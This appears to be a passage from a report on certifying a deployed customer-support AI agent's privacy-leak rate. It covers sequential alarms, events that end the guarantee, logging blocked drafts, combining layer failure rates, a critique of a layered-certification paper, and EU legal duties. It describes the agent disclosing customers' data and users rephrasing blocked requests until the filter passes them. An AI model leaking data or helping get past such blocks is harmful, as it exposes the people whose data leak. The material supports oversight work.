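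By Ville's inequality, an agent within the limit sets off the alarm in a given week with probability at most 1/260. Over the 13 weeks of the release, the chance of any false alarm is at most 13/260, or 5%.

With about 31,000 sessions a week, the alarm goes off if four disclosures are detected within the first 2,700 sessions, or ten at any point in the week. If the true rate were 0.23%, the alarm would typically go off after half a day and five or six disclosures. At 0.1%, it would take about a day and a half.

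Without the weekly restart, the score would fall so low after 100,000 clean sessions that it would take about 20 disclosures in quick succession just to bring it back to 1.

The alarm often misses small excesses. If the agent disclosed data at twice the tolerated rate, it would still pass most weeks. Over the whole release, though, the grader would find about 64 disclosures instead of the 32 that the tolerance allows, so the company should also plan a check of the total. Both checks require the company to grade sessions promptly, because a customer may take weeks to complain and the person whose data leaked may never find out.

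### What ends the guarantee early

The evidence describes one configuration and one population, and a change to either can make it irrelevant. Counts from the old model don't apply to a new one. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose certifying agents layer by layer, and note that every probability has to be estimated again from new runs after a model update. A company that rents its model should therefore ask for a fixed version, because the provider could otherwise end the guarantee by changing the model without notice.

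Adding a new tool or customer group also ends the guarantee, as does editing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives in every session. Prompt edits are the easiest change to overlook because anyone can make one in a minute. If the company edits the prompt every week, it will never have a valid guarantee for the agent in service. The company can instead hold the edits and test them together once a quarter.

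Other changes are outside the company's control. Williams and colleagues list world events, seasonal use and privacy updates that alter which data a developer may replay. The company can track the mix of sessions each week and move the expiry date earlier if, for example, damage claims double.

To renew the guarantee for an unchanged agent, the company can use the live sessions as a new log. Bensalem and colleagues suggest e-processes for this because the results stay valid as data keep arriving, although the intervals are wider. For the next version of the agent, the company can use the same sessions only for a replay, so the guarantee must again include an allowance for replay error.

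### Interventions change the next log

Suppose the alarm goes off and the company finds that 90% of disclosures involve customers with namesakes, who account for 0.5% of sessions. It sends those sessions to staff, and the agent's disclosures fall by 90%. A year later, a new manager sees few disclosures in the log, decides the rerouting is unnecessary and ends it, and the rate goes back up tenfold.

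The log was clean because of the block, so it contained no evidence of how the agent would behave without the block. Similarly, if the company stores only the replies that customers saw after filtering, it can't work out later whether a looser filter threshold would have been safe.

The company should therefore let the agent write a draft even in blocked sessions, and store the draft, its filter score and the reason for the block. The grader can then count the disclosures that would have happened. Drafts don't show how customers would have responded, so the company can also randomly pick a small share of blocked sessions and have staff approve each draft before it goes out. If it records the probability that a session is picked, it can reweight those sessions later.

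Some customers will also rephrase a blocked request until it gets through, and the log will show the successful version as an ordinary session. The company should link the successful version to the blocked attempts, or it will count a failure of the block as normal traffic.

### Combining guarantees for components

Different teams may test the login check, the database permissions and the filter separately. How the three failure rates combine depends on how a violation occurs.

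If any single failure can make a session unsafe, the rate of unsafe sessions is at most the sum of the failure rates. With failure rates of 2, 1 and 5 in 100,000, at most 8 in 100,000 sessions are unsafe. If a leak requires two safeguards to fail together, the leak rate is at most the smaller of their failure rates. For example, if permissions fail in 1 of 10,000 sessions and a filter fails in 1 of 1,000, both fail in 1 of 10 million sessions if the failures are independent. But if both safeguards rely on the same customer number, a wrong number could make them fail together, and the leak rate could be as high as 1 in 10,000.

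Bensalem and colleagues deal with the first case, in which every layer has to work. They give each layer an assume–guarantee contract: if the layer's assumption holds, it delivers its guarantee with a stated probability. Each guarantee provides the assumption of the next layer. Their example is a robot that visits residents of a care home:

- The user layer checks the plan against the caregiver's instructions and the home's rules before the robot observes anything.
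- The operational layer checks whether current conditions are among those the robot is certified for, and blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way.
- The functional layer limits speed and force while the robot moves.

Let *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ be the probabilities that the layers deliver their guarantees. Without any assumption about how failures coincide,

P(safe) ≥ *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ − 2.

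With the paper's illustrative values of 95%, 90% and 92%, this is 77%. The exact value is a product:

P(safe) = *p*₁ × *p*₂|₁ × *p*₃|₁₂,

where *p*₂|₁ is the second layer's success rate in runs where the first succeeded, and *p*₃|₁₂ the third layer's in runs where both earlier ones did. If the first layer removes plans that would have caused trouble later, these rates can exceed 90% and 92%. The paper assumes 94% and 96%, which gives 85.7%.

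Another formula in the paper is wrong as described. It adds the probability that each pair of layers fails together to the 77%. The result is an upper limit on safety, not a lower limit as the paper claims, because a run in which all three layers fail is subtracted three times and added back three times, so it counts as safe. In the paper's own example, the supposed lower limit is 83.0%, but the exact value from the same inputs is 82.6%. Adding the probabilities for only two of the three pairs gives a valid lower limit of 81%.

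The 82.6% and 85.7% figures both come from exact formulas for the same probability, so they should agree. They differ because the paper's illustrative inputs are inconsistent. A company using the method would need to estimate all its inputs from the same runs.

The title's claim that three layers are "structurally required" also goes further than the proof. The proof shows that a design with fewer layers either breaks one of three requirements or contains the three stages implicitly. A single program that checks the plan, then the surroundings, then the movement counts as three layers, so it can't be a counterexample. Bensalem and colleagues reply that hidden stages are harder to audit, which is a good reason to separate them but doesn't prove that separation is necessary. The third layer also has less to limit in a support agent, which has no speed or force.

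Estimating the probabilities is the larger practical difficulty, because each step of an agent's run depends on the earlier ones and one language model may serve several layers. The paper calls its formulas "a principled certification target rather than deployable certificates". Sampling errors also combine across layers, so the company would have to tighten each layer's bound, as it does when it tests several rules.

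An ordinary contract also guarantees nothing once its assumption fails. Bensalem and colleagues would prefer contracts whose guarantee weakens in proportion to the violation. That requires measuring how far a situation is from the assumed ones. Such measures exist for speeds and distances, but not yet for the meaning of a customer's message.

### Legal duties in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires "high-risk" systems to be monitored and to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers, who develop the systems, and deployers, who use them, must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The support company would need to keep its logs for longer than six months to compare one December with the next.

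Providers must also monitor their systems after release. Article 72, reproduced in Springlex's *Post-market monitoring by providers and post-market monitoring plan for high-risk AI systems* (2024), requires them to collect and analyse performance data actively and systematically to evaluate whether the system still complies. They need a written monitoring plan, which forms part of the technical documentation. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, requires the European Commission to publish guidance and a template for the plan by 2 September 2027.

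The amendment also postponed the duties themselves. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the Future of Privacy Forum, gives the new dates:

| High-risk systems | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Annex III includes employment, education and access to essential services, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The annex probably doesn't cover a shop's support agent, but it would cover a bank's agent that assesses customers' creditworthiness.

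As Levy and Perl found, the Act sets no numerical tolerance. The 2024 text requires providers to test high-risk systems against predefined metrics and probabilistic thresholds, but lets them choose the thresholds. This year's amendment also gives no figure. It bans certain systems that can produce sexual images of people without their consent unless they have adequate safeguards, and its explanatory text accepts safeguards that "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images.

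The Act's definition of "substantial modification" is narrower than the support company's expiry rule. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, defines the term as a change that the provider did not plan in its initial assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. A planned update to the system prompt may not qualify, but it would still make the company's 0.23% out of date.

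Data protection law applies whether or not the agent is high-risk. The General Data Protection Regulation requires the company to report a personal data breach to the authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. The company should write that deadline into the last row of its statement.
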